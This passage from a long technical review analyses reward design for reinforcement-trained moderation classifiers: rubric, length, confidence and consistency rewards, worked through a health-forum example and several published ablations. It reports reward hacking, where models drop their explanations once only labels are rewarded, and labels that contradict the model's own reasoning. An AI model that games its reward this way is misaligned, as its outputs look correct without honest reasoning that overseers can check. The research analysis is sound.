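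The experiment started with expert labels for all 677 examples, so it saved computation but no labelling. The method could save labelling too, because finding disagreements between a model's answers does not require knowing the right one. The forum could run an untrained model six times on several thousand unlabelled posts and send its reviewers only the posts with mixed labels. Reviewers would never see posts that the model gives the same wrong label all six times, because without an expert label these look the same as easy posts.

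Outsiders cannot check Meta's figures directly because the data are private and the paper identifies the tasks only as Task 1, Task 2 and Task 3. The experiments on GSPR and RSafe use public datasets and support the broader claim that reinforcement improves policy labelling, but neither compares reinforcement on a few hundred examples with supervised training on tens of thousands. A replication would need a published labelling policy and a large set of posts that experts have labelled to one standard, and it would have to run both training methods on samples from that set.

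## How are explanations rewarded, and do the labels improve?

In Meta's experiments, models that were rewarded for correct labels but not for their reasoning gradually stopped explaining themselves. In a typical training run shown by Liu and colleagues, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. By the end, the model wrote a very short or empty explanation followed by "True" or "False". On the health forum, such a model might start by comparing "Take two" with both rules and end up writing only "This post breaks the policy. True."

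Researchers have tried to restore the explanations by rewarding their length, their content, or the confidence of the label that follows them. The labels often improved too, but in two of the studies the added reward also depended on the correct label, so better explanations may not have caused the improvement.

### Reward hacking or an efficient solution?

Liu and colleagues describe the shortening as reward hacking. They think the model takes a shortcut to the label instead of learning how the policy works, and they report that performance soon stopped improving when they rewarded only the label. If they are right, labels given without explanations should be least accurate on posts like the leaflet one, where the label depends on an exception.

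The shortening could also be efficient, since the model was rewarded for correct labels and learned to produce them in fewer words. *GenCLS++* (2025), a study of text classification, reports the same rapid shortening and notes that other researchers have seen it in commonsense questions and image classification. In response, the researchers told the model to answer directly, without reasoning.

Shorter reasoning can work well even on mathematics. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often shortens answers even when the reward doesn't penalize length, while correctness stays the same or improves. On one mathematics benchmark, a model's correct answers averaged 3,204 tokens and its wrong answers 10,436. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes, because hard problems probably lead to both.

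Liu and colleagues report that the labels stopped improving as the reasoning shrank, but not that they got worse, so the shortening alone is weak evidence of harm to the labels. Better evidence comes from their later experiments, in which F1 rose after they also rewarded the reasoning. Even if the labels are just as good, the forum loses something when the reasoning shrinks, because a member who appeals wants to know which rule the post broke.

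Shorter explanations can also look more accurate than they are. Liu and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro and a dedicated hallucination detector to check the reasoning for unsupported claims, and found that the error rate fell during training. They attribute most of the fall to shorter explanations, which make fewer claims and so have fewer chances to be wrong.

### Why a program cannot check the explanation

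Programmers can check code by compiling it and running tests, and mathematicians can often check a proof step by step with software. Moderation has no equivalent, or as Liu and colleagues put it, no "safety compiler". A program can check whether the label "violation" matches the expert label, but it can't establish by a fixed procedure that Rule 2 fails to protect the leaflet post. Someone has to read the post and decide whether the writer *only* repeats the leaflet.

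*RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text, avoids free-form explanations for this reason and tests the intermediate claims directly. The forum could do the same by asking separately whether the post recommends a dose and whether it only repeats the leaflet's dose. Experts can label the answers to both questions.

Some systems may not need a separate reward for their text. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), one model summarizes the content, and the label depends on the summary and the policy. The paper defines rewards for faithful and fluent summaries but gives both a weight of zero, because a label reward and a KL penalty were enough to maintain both qualities. A summary that leaves out "Take two" would lead to the wrong label, so the label reward already discourages it. Meta's model still had the whole post available when it chose its label, so it could drop its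 reasoning without losing much reward.

### Meta's four rewards

Liu and colleagues combined four rewards with equal weights:

> reward = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.25 × format + 0.25 × length + 0.25 × rubric

The accuracy and format rewards are the usual ones. The length reward encourages outputs within a target range. For the rubric reward, a judge model or a person checks whether the reasoning follows the instructions, agrees with the policy and applies the task's criteria correctly. In a profile-matching task, for example, one check is whether the reasoning correctly compares the two profile images. The result is a single score for the whole output.

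*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes a general form for such rubrics. A judge can check each criterion separately, and each has a weight. The judge receives material that the model being trained does not see, such as a reference solution. A simple rubric score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

For the leaflet post, the forum's rubric might look like this:

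| Check | Weight |
|---|---|
| The explanation says that the writer recommends two tablets | 3 |
| It states the exception correctly, including "only" | 2 |
| It explains why the exception does not cover this post | 3 |
| It makes no false claim about the post or the policy | 2 |

Suppose the model produces four rollouts, all in the right format, and the target length is 15 to 60 words. The last column uses Meta's equal weights.

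| Explanation | Label | Rubric | Length | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The writer recommends two tablets, which breaks Rule 1. Rule 2 covers posts that only repeat the leaflet's dose, and this one goes further." | Violation | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "The writer tells people to take two tablets." | Violation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 |
| "The leaflet gives one tablet. Rule 2 allows a post that only repeats the leaflet's dose." | Allowed | 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 |
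| None | Violation | 0.2 | 0 | 0.55 |

The second explanation earns 5 of the 10 points, a score of 0.5, because it mentions the two tablets and contains no false claim. The empty explanation earns 2 points because it contains no false claim either. A forum could prevent this by giving every empty explanation a rubric score of zero.

The wrong label receives a higher reward than the correct label with no explanation. In GRPO, the full explanation has an advantage of +1.71, the short explanation −0.38, the wrong label −0.52 and the correct label with no explanation −0.80, so training discourages the last more strongly than the wrong label. To guarantee that a correct label scores higher than a wrong one in the same format, the accuracy weight must exceed the length and rubric weights combined. With equal weights, it is half their sum.

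### Meta's results

Liu and colleagues tested the rewards on Task 1 with two models. The table gives F1, with the reported intervals in brackets.

| Rewards | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Accuracy, format and length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Accuracy, format, length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

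The length reward helped only Qwen2.5-VL, whose recall rose from 0.49 to 0.67 while its precision hardly changed. Adding the rubric raised F1 for both models, by 12 points for Qwen3 and 6 for Qwen2.5-VL. Precision reached 0.54 for both, up from 0.41 and 0.45.

For each model, all the intervals overlap, even those for the first and last rows. There could still be a real difference, particularly if every version labelled the same posts, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Comparing the versions post by post would have been more sensitive. The rubric helped both models, which is some evidence that the gain is real.

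In this experiment, the rubric was always added to the length reward, so the results do not show how the rubric would perform without the length reward. On Task 3, the researchers added a rubric directly to the accuracy and format rewards and report a 4% higher PRAUC. Human annotators could verify the rubric labels for that task, so the result is more convincing than one that relies on a judge model alone.

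The rubric score also kept rising for most of training, even after the label reward had levelled off. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning more about the structure of the task. The model could also have been learning to write what the judge scores highly.

### Paying for longer reasoning

A length reward can prevent empty explanations, but it can also encourage padding. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a classifier for hateful and propagandistic memes, using a reward that penalizes very short reasoning but stops increasing once the reasoning reaches a minimum length. It also rewards similarity to a reference explanation that GPT-4o wrote and human annotators validated.

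With supervised fine-tuning alone, their model had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.78 on English hateful memes and 0.54 on Arabic propaganda memes. Reinforcement with all the rewards raised these to 0.80 and 0.60. The length reward is only one part of the reinforcement stage that produced these gains.

*RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, has a simpler safeguard. It scores the agent's behaviour against a rubric and deducts 0.6 if the reasoning in the final response is empty. This stops the agent from omitting its reasoning, but a single sentence would be enough to avoid the penalty.

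Longer reasoning can make the labels worse. *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (2025) added a length reward when training a model to identify aircraft in photographs. Accuracy fell, although the reasoning looked better and more coherent in the examples inspected. The effect of length depended on the difficulty of the task, so a forum might see a benefit on posts that involve exceptions and none on obvious sales offers.

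### A critique from a model that knows the label

In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a classifier for short video advertisements at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The model reads video frames and a transcript of the speech. It must name the scenario, such as misleading marketing, and the type of violation, such as exaggerated income claims.

The researchers first gave the model supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that a larger model had written. They then used GRPO with three rewards added together:

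> reward = rule + format + critique

The rule reward is 1 if the model names the correct scenario and type, 0.5 if only the scenario is correct, and 0 otherwise. The critique reward comes from a second model, the guide model, which receives the reasoning, the correct labels and the moderation guidelines. It writes weighted criteria for each answer, such as whether the reasoning is causally clear. It then scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, where 1 means both the reasoning and the conclusion agree with the policy.

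This saves moderators from writing a rubric for every kind of advertisement. But it may work poorly with GRPO, because the guide model could choose strict criteria for one rollout and lenient ones for another in the same group. The difference in their scores would then be weak evidence of which explanation is better.

The ablation, a comparison in which the researchers add the parts of the method one at a time, gave these results:

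| Training | Scenario and type both correct | F1 | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.3% | 0.867 | 0.776 |
| With rule-based reinforcement | 80.1% | 0.894 | 0.781 |
| With the critique reward as well | 91.4% | 0.969 | 0.845 |

The critique reward improved the labels far more than reinforcement without it did. However, the guide model is given the correct label and scores the conclusion along with the reasoning, so the critique reward is partly a second reward for a correct label. Yang and colleagues could have tested this by doubling the weight of the rule reward or by withholding the correct labels from the guide model, but their ablation does neither.

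The consistency score, which is meant to measure the quality of the reasoning, also comes from a guide model that applies moderation principles, so one would expect it to rise after training on a similar score. The figures for harmless advertisements are harder to interpret, because the finished model has a reported accuracy of 98.6% on the class with no risk but a reported recall of only 78.1% on non-risky advertisements. If the recall figure is right, the model wrongly flags about one harmless advertisement in five.

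### Confidence as a measure of the explanation

Mei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExPO-HM*, reward explanations without a judge. They train models to explain a meme before deciding whether it is hateful. With ordinary GRPO, the explanations often missed which group a meme attacked or how, and the answers averaged 28 tokens. The researchers made three changes, modelled on how human moderators learn the job:

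1. **Policy manual.** They turned the dataset's guidelines into a list of categories with definitions, such as "dehumanizing" and "inciting violence". In a supervised warm-up, the model read this list with each meme and learned to name the category.
2. **Curriculum.** The first half of the GRPO training was entirely about naming categories. The second half was an equal mix of those tasks and the simpler choice between hateful and benign.
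3. **Confidence reward.** They added a reward based on *Conditional Decision Entropy* (CDE), which measures how uncertain the model is about the label after it has written its explanation.

For two labels, the entropy in bits is

> H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of one label, given the content and the explanation. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives both labels equal probability. The researchers' reasoning is that a good explanation should lead to a confident and correct decision, and a poor one should leave the model unsure.

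With their default settings, a confident correct label earns up to 0.2 and a confident wrong one loses 0.05. The values change gradually between an entropy of 0.1 and 0.5:

| Probability of the chosen label | Entropy | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.20 |

(The printed formulas apply the weight of 0.2 twice, which would make these values five times smaller. The table follows the text, which gives 0.2 as the maximum.)

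An uncertain mistake earns the same bonus as a confident correct answer, but a correct label also earns an accuracy reward of 1. In the choice between hateful and benign, a correct label therefore always earns a higher reward than a wrong one in the same format. Meta's equal weights do not guarantee this.

CDE does not depend on the explanation's content. If the model writes that the forum bans all talk of medicines and then gives "violation" a probability of 99%, it receives the full bonus. Mei and colleagues defend CDE as a measure of quality by showing that it correlates with a judge model's scores (r = −0.78), but the 60 data points are averages for different models and training methods. A better-trained model may do better on both measures, so the correlation does not show that CDE can identify the better of two explanations for the same meme.

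The ablation on the HatefulMemes dataset used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each row adds one change to the row above:

| Training | Hateful or benign (F1) | Attack type (F1) | Target group (F1) | Judge's score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warm-up and GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 5.2 |
| Policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 5.6 |
| Curriculum | 78.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 5.8 |
| CDE reward | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 6.2 |

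The CDE reward raised the score for the basic decision by 2.7 points and each category score by about 1 point. The policy manual raised the attack-type score much more, by nearly 10 points. The curriculum almost doubled the length of the answers, to 52 tokens, even though length was not rewarded. The model seems to have more to explain when it names a category than when it chooses between two labels.

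Imitating human explanations in the warm-up was less effective than using the policy manual, and the finished model reached an F1 of 79.2 and a judge's score of 5.7. Mei and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the difference between human explanations and the text the model would produce itself.

A model that gets more labels right can also get a higher score from the judge, even if its explanations are no better. The judge, GPT-4o mini, compares each explanation with one a person wrote, but it is also given the model's label. All the memes in this test are hateful, and in a reworded version of the judge's instructions, the researchers capped the score at 2 if the model had called the meme benign.

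Human raters also scored the new explanations higher, giving them an average of 2.2 with the full method, compared with 1.6 for ordinary GRPO, on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means that a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits.

### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, wanted shorter reasoning. Their classifier handles text, images, video and audio, and labels both a user's prompt and an AI model's response as harmful or harmless. A penalty on every long answer could discourage the model from thinking through difficult cases, so they apply it only when both labels are correct:

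> reward = format × (accuracy − length penalty)

Each correct label earns an accuracy reward of 0.5. The length penalty starts at 250 tokens and grows ever more slowly towards a maximum of 0.4. An answer with two correct labels earns 1 at 250 tokens, 0.92 at 300 and 0.70 at 500, and never less than 0.6. An answer with one correct label earns 0.5 at any length, so the model can't gain by giving up a correct label to shorten its answer.

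The ablation compares the classifier after supervised fine-tuning, after GRPO without the length penalty, and after GRPO with it. Each cell gives the result for the 3-billion-parameter model, then for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.3 / 85.4 | 71.5 / 71.8 | 278 / 280 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 86.2 / 86.1 | 71.4 / 73.1 | 281 / 280 |
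| GRPO with the penalty | 86.2 / 86.4 | 72.8 / 72.9 | 177 / 177 |

The penalty cut the length by more than a third. F1 stayed almost the same, except that the smaller model gained 1.3 points on responses. For these models, about 100 tokens of reasoning contributed little or nothing to the labels.

In the middle row, the reasoning did not shrink when the reward covered only accuracy and format, which conflicts with Meta's result. The supervised stage is a more likely cause of the difference than the KL penalty, which neither group used. Zhu and colleagues trained their models for three rounds on 181,000 examples with written reasoning, and Liu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement kept the structure of the reasoning stable. The 28-token answers in the meme study also fit this explanation, because that model's warm-up used labels without explanations. Nobody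 has tested this by changing only the warm-up.

The ablation does not score the explanations, so it is unclear whether the missing 100 tokens were repetition or included steps that a moderator would want to see, such as checking whether an exception applies.

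## How can consistency be rewarded without rewarding consistent errors?

A classifier that is usually right usually gives the same label each time it sees the same content, so a reward for correct labels already encourages repeat consistency. That reward does less to encourage reasoning-label consistency, and several research groups have added a bonus for answers whose reasoning supports their label, but wrong answers can earn this bonus too.

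Of five published systems that reward or select for consistency, only one labels content under a written safety policy, and its developers trained it without reinforcement learning. The other four compare answers, detect AI-generated content or solve visual problems. Their experiments are good evidence of how each consistency bonus changes training, but weak evidence of how much it would improve a policy classifier.

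### What a correctness reward does on its own

Liu and colleagues describe no reward for agreement between rollouts, but their results suggest that training made repeated rollouts more consistent anyway. Using 32 rollouts instead of one raised maj@N (the share of cases where at least half the rollouts are right) by 5 points before training and only 1 point after it, and a majority vote adds little when the rollouts already agree. The smaller gain does not prove that consistency rose, because voting helps on posts that the model usually gets right and hurts on posts that it usually gets wrong, and these effects can cancel out.

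The chance that at least half the rollouts are right can be far below the chance that at least one is. Suppose the model labels the leaflet post correctly 40% of the time. Among eight rollouts, there is a 98% chance that at least one is right but only a 41% chance that at least half are. With more rollouts, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches zero. A large gap between the two measures means that, for many posts, the model can produce the right label but usually doesn't.

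Repeat consistency does not rise steadily as the model improves on such a post:

| Share of rollouts with the right label | Chance that two rollouts match |
|---|---|
| 20% | 68% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |

To get from 20% right to 90% right, the model has to become less consistent before it becomes more consistent. One problem with rewarding matching labels without using the expert label is that the reward would work against the first part of that improvement.

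### Labels that contradict their reasoning

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos and images. Ordinary GRPO raised its average accuracy from 61.1% to 61.5% on three video benchmarks and from 56.8% to 58.3% on two mathematics benchmarks. But according to a judge model, the share of its answers that followed from its reasoning fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista (mathematics) and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU (video). Human experts who checked 50 answers from each of these benchmarks also found a drop, but of only three answers on MathVista and two on MMVU.

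Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) also found mismatches between reasoning and answer in *CORA*, where they trained four vision models with rewards for correct answers and format. The mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common. They were rarer in spatial questions, where a model can often read the answer directly from the picture, than in mathematics and puzzles.

The two groups differ on whether the reasoning or the final answer tends to be right when they conflict. Huang and colleagues examined an existing video model and found correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer in 18.4% of cases on MMVU, and wrong reasoning followed by a correct answer in only 2.5%. In the mismatches that Cao and colleagues collected, the final answer was right more often than the one the reasoning implied. Making the answer follow the reasoning would therefore fix many errors in the first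 setting but could introduce some in the second. A forum would need to find out which pattern its own classifier shows before rewarding consistency.

### Added and conditional bonuses

Suppose the model produces four rollouts for the leaflet post and labels it "allowed" in all of them. The expert label is "violation", so none earns a correctness reward. The reasoning supports the wrong label in two rollouts, and in the other two it is sound but the label contradicts it. The table compares giving a 0.5 bonus to every consistent rollout with giving it only to consistent rollouts whose label is also correct.

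| Reasoning before "allowed" | Added bonus: reward, advantage | Conditional bonus: reward, advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The writer quotes the leaflet, so Rule 2 applies | 0.5, +1 | 0, 0 |
| The post repeats the leaflet's dose, so the exception covers it | 0.5, +1 | 0, 0 |
| The writer recommends two tablets, which breaks Rule 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| "Take two" goes beyond the leaflet, so Rule 2 does not apply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

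With the added bonus, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.25, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A plain correctness reward gives the same advantages to a group with two correct and two wrong labels, so training reinforces the consistent mistakes as strongly as it would reinforce those correct labels. It also discourages the only two rollouts with a correct reading of the post.

Making the bonus smaller doesn't help if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, because a bonus of 0.05 then gives the same advantages as a bonus of 0.5. If the trainer skips that division, a bonus of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.25 and −0.25, and a smaller bonus does less damage.

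The conditional bonus applies only to correct labels, so if all four rollouts are wrong, all four rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one rollout is right and consistent, one is right but inconsistent and two are wrong, the rewards are 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.35, +0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. Both correct rollouts become more likely, and the consistent one is reinforced more strongly.

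### Being right in both orders

A model that judges which of two responses to an instruction is better often changes its verdict when their order changes. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, tried to train a model to avoid this. They used 22,000 pairs of responses for which they already knew the better one. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. For 17,000 user requests, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, so its answer was a worse response to the original.

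Both orders of each pair of responses were in the same training batch. In one version of the training, the judge earned a reward of 1 only if it chose the better response in both orders. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model on the part of a benchmark that tests correctness. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies the paper reports for each order and for both together.

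| Training | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| Each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| Both orders, rewarded separately | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Both orders, rewarded only if both are right | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

The joint reward reduced the number of verdicts that depended on the order. But average accuracy in a single order hardly changed (58.8% with separate rewards and 58.3% with the joint one), and the judge was more often wrong in both orders.

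A conditional reward can increase consistent errors because it gives no reward for being right in only one order. A judge that cannot tell which response is better will be right in both orders 25% of the time if it guesses separately each time, and 50% of the time if it picks a response at random and sticks to it. Sticking to one response doubles both its expected reward and its share of consistent errors, without improving its judgement. This side effect is not inevitable. On a second benchmark, JudgeBench, a judge trained with the joint reward was right in both orders 45.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% without that reward, while consistent errors hardly increased (27.5% to 28.5%).

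Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores each response on its own, from 0 to 10, so the order of the responses cannot affect the scores. On the first benchmark, it scored the better response higher in 53.8% of pairs, tied in 9.4%, and scored the worse response higher in the remaining 36.8%. Swapping the order would not reveal these errors.

The health forum's classifier labels one post at a time, so it has no pair of answers to swap. The closest equivalent is to change the order of the rules. A trainer could show the classifier the leaflet post once with Rule 2 first and once with Rule 2 last, and reward it only if it answers "violation" both times.

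### Comparing the reasoning, the label and the truth

Niu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *IVT-Guard*, trained a model to decide whether an image, video or text is real or AI-generated and to explain the evidence. During reinforcement, they removed the final verdict from each rollout and gave the remaining text to a small judge model, which replied "real", "fake" or "uncertain". They then compared the judge's reply, the original verdict and the true label:

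> reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.2 × consistency

Accuracy and format are each 1 or 0. For a rollout in the right format, the possible rewards are:

| Final verdict | Verdict the reasoning supports | Consistency score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1.2 |
| Right | Uncertain | 0 | 1.0 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Uncertain | 0 | 0.1 |
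| Wrong | Right | −1 | −0.1 |

A right verdict always earns more than a wrong one, and a consistent error gets no bonus. But the penalty in the last row causes the same problem as the added bonus. If all four verdicts are wrong, and the reasoning supports the wrong verdict in two cases and the correct one in the other two, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. Changing the −1 in the last row to 0 would prevent this.

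The penalty could push the model to act on its own sound reasoning. But GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, so it discourages the sound reasoning along with the wrong verdict.

In the ablation, Niu and colleagues compared this reward with ordinary GRPO from the same starting model. On content from generators absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 92.0% to 93.5% for images and from 81.9% to 82.8% for video. For text it barely changed, from 97.9% to 98.0%. They compared only accuracy, so the ablation does not show whether the reasoning and the verdict agreed more often.

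### A trained scorer for consistency

Using a large model to judge every rollout is expensive, so Cao and colleagues trained a small text classifier to do it. They used GPT-5 to label reasoning and answers from training runs as consistent or inconsistent, selected about 90,000 examples, and trained the classifier on 80% of them. It takes the question and the reasoning and estimates the probability that the answer follows. On the held-out examples, it was right 97% of the time for puzzles but only 81% for mathematics, where it missed about a quarter of the inconsistent answers.

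The scorer does not receive the correct answer, so its reward is an added bonus. To prevent it from overwhelming the correctness reward, they calculate two advantages and combine them:

> Aᵢ = α × (taskᵢ − μ_task) / (σ_task + ε) + β × (consᵢ − μ_cons) / (σ_cons + ε)

Here *task* is the reward for accuracy and format, *cons* is the consistency reward, and each has its own group mean μ and standard deviation σ. For mathematics and puzzles with the main 7-billion-parameter model, α was 1 and β was 0.5. In the forum's group of four wrong labels, the first term is zero. If the scorer gives the consistent rollouts 1 and the others 0, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 respectively. Separating the rewards halves the reinforcement of consistent errors but does not remove it.

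The formula also seems to cancel one of the safeguards, the gradual reduction of the consistency reward on spatial questions. The researchers multiply that reward by a weight that starts at 0.3 and halves every 40 steps, and they switch the reward off when the weight falls below 0.05. Dividing by σ_cons cancels the weight, so by the printed formula the reward would keep its full effect for about 100 steps and then stop.

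The ablation compares three ways of training the 7-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers that the model's reasoning does not support.

| Benchmark | Correctness and format only | Consistency added to the same reward | Separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial) | 77.8% / 8.1% | 76.1% / 1.2% | 78.2% / 7.4% |
| MathVision | 13.0% / 15.8% | 14.1% / 10.6% | 17.0% / 8.3% |
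| MathVista | 67.9% / 9.9% | 68.1% / 0.5% | 69.3% / 6.5% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% / 16.3% | 75.3% / 0.6% | 76.6% / 3.4% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% / 12.5% | 30.8% / 3.3% | 31.8% / 2.5% |

Adding the bonus to the same reward removed almost all mismatches on three benchmarks, but on three of the five, accuracy fell below that of correctness-only training. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the later part of training, when the rollouts in a group are often all right or all wrong. Their consistency scores still vary, so consistency determines the update. The forum's group of four wrong labels is an example.

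Separate advantages gave the best accuracy on all five benchmarks, but the model also gave more answers that were consistent but wrong. On MathVision, the share of answers that were consistent and right rose from 9.1% to 15.5%, while the share that were consistent but wrong rose from 30.2% to 53.8%. Among consistent answers, 23% were right before and 22% after, so consistency was no better a sign of a right answer. The result was better on PuzzleVQA, where consistent and right answers rose by 11 percentage points and consistent but wrong ones by less than 2.

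The MathVision breakdown needs some caution because it puts 61% of the original model's answers in the inconsistent categories, compared with 15.8% in the ablation. The breakdown may include incomplete answers that the ablation leaves out. If so, part of the rise in consistent errors comes from the model finishing answers that it previously left incomplete.

### Shuffling the options

Huang and colleagues test consistency without a judge. After the model has written its reasoning and chosen an option, they shuffle the options, give the model the same reasoning again and ask for a second choice. They add a reward that depends on both choices:

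| First and second choice | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Both right | 1 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.9 |
| The same wrong option twice | 0.3 |
| Two different wrong options | 0 |

The model also receives the usual rewards for a correct first choice and for format. The second choice requires no new reasoning, so training took only 24% more computing time in one comparison. Compared with ordinary GRPO, average accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.7% on the video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on the mathematics benchmarks. Consistency, as measured by a judge, had fallen under GRPO but recovered to 87.5% on MathVista and 82.8% on MMVU.

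This design explicitly rewards consistent errors. Accuracy on MMVU was 64.3% without this reward, 65.6% with a reward of 0.3 and 62.9% with a reward of 0.5. The researchers suggest that a moderate reward stabilizes learning. The evidence is weak because it consists of one score per setting on one benchmark, and the highest score is also the MMVU result they report for the method.

The same numbers would work differently on the forum, because it has only two labels. Two wrong choices would always match, so a wrong first label would earn 0.3 if the second was also wrong and 0.9 if the second was right. In a group of four wrong first labels, two of each kind, the consistent errors would get an advantage of −1 and the others +1. Niu and colleagues' reward does the opposite, giving its largest penalty to a wrong verdict after sound reasoning. It discourages sound reasoning to remove the wrong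 label, while the first approach reinforces a wrong label to keep the reasoning. Giving the reasoning and the label separate advantages might avoid this trade-off, but neither group does so.

Shuffling also measures something different from the judge. Ordinary GRPO lowered consistency according to the judge but raised the share of answers that survived shuffling from 31.4% to 49.8% on MMVU. On another video benchmark, the share before reinforcement was 5.9%. Reasoning that ends with "the answer is (C)" points to a different option after the shuffle, so a model that follows it faithfully will fail. Renumbering the forum's rules would also catch the habit of citing a label without its content, because an explanation that says only "Rule 2 applies" would become misleading, while one that describes the exception would still make sense.

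### Filtering explanations for a safety classifier

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, work on the forum's kind of task. Their classifier reads a safety constitution, which is a written list of risks and rules, and labels prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. They define "policy execution consistency" as a weighted average of two scores from judge models:

> consistency = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment

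Grounding measures whether the explanation applies the constitution correctly to the content. Entailment measures whether the label follows from the explanation. The weight λ is between 0 and 1.

The researchers gave a teacher model the constitution, the content and the correct label, and asked it for an explanation. They discarded examples with low consistency scores and used the rest for supervised fine-tuning. Every example ends in the dataset's label, so a consistent but wrong answer can enter the training data only if that label is wrong. The filter therefore plays a similar role to a conditional bonus in reinforcement learning, which rewards consistency only when the answer is correct.

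In the second part of the method, the researchers identify the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that contribute most to writing the explanation and to choosing the label. They then penalize the model when the activity of these heads departs from the pattern found in highly consistent examples.

Both parts raised the consistency score, but the score predicted accuracy poorly. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the classifier without the teacher's explanations scored 8.53 for consistency on prompts, with an F1 of 74.1. The classifier without the internal penalty had a lower consistency score, 8.20, but a higher F1, 80.6. With both parts, the figures were 8.86 and 81.0. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the researchers also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It scored higher than their own method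 for consistency on prompts (9.65 against 9.36) but had a lower F1 (80.7 against 81.6).

Removing grounding from the filter lowered F1 by about 1.6 points, while removing entailment lowered it by about 0.7. Both drops are small, but a larger drop for grounding fits the task, because an explanation that misquotes Rule 2 can lead logically to the wrong label. The reinforcement systems' bonuses for reasoning-label consistency reward only the equivalent of entailment. A forum could also reward grounding if it had a judge that could reliably tell whether an explanation applies the rules correctly.

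### When the expert label is wrong

A conditional bonus protects against consistent errors only if the expert label is correct. If a reviewer mistakenly marks the leaflet post "allowed", the same four rollouts all match the expert label. A plain correctness reward gives each one 1, so there is no update. The conditional bonus raises the reward to 1.5 for the two rollouts that misapply Rule 2 and leaves it at 1 for the two with sound reasoning. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as with the added bonus when the expert label was correct, so training teaches the model to justify the reviewer's mistaken label.

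If the model instead labels the post "violation" in all four rollouts, the conditional bonus is zero every time and the model learns nothing, however good its explanations are. An added bonus would at least reinforce the explanations that support the correct label.

Filtering the teacher's explanations carries a similar risk. A teacher that receives the label "allowed" has to justify it, and may do so by leaving the word "only" out of Rule 2. The explanation might then score 5 out of 10 for grounding and 10 for entailment. With equal weights, the average is 7.5, which could be enough to pass. Requiring a separate minimum score for grounding would make this less likely.

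Mismatches between reasoning and label can also help a forum find its reviewers' mistakes. If the model keeps reasoning that a post breaks Rule 1 although the expert label is "allowed", either the model or the reviewer has misread the post. Once training has rewarded explanations that fit the expert labels, these mismatches will be much harder to find, so the forum should send the mismatched posts back to its reviewers before it introduces the bonus.

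## What goes wrong when agreement is rewarded in place of correctness?

A consistency bonus normally supplements a reward for correct labels. Some researchers leave out the correct labels and reward the model only for agreeing with its own majority answer, which would save months of expert labelling. Training on expert labels can also reward agreement instead of correctness, because experts sometimes make the same mistake.

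### Rewarding the model's own majority answer

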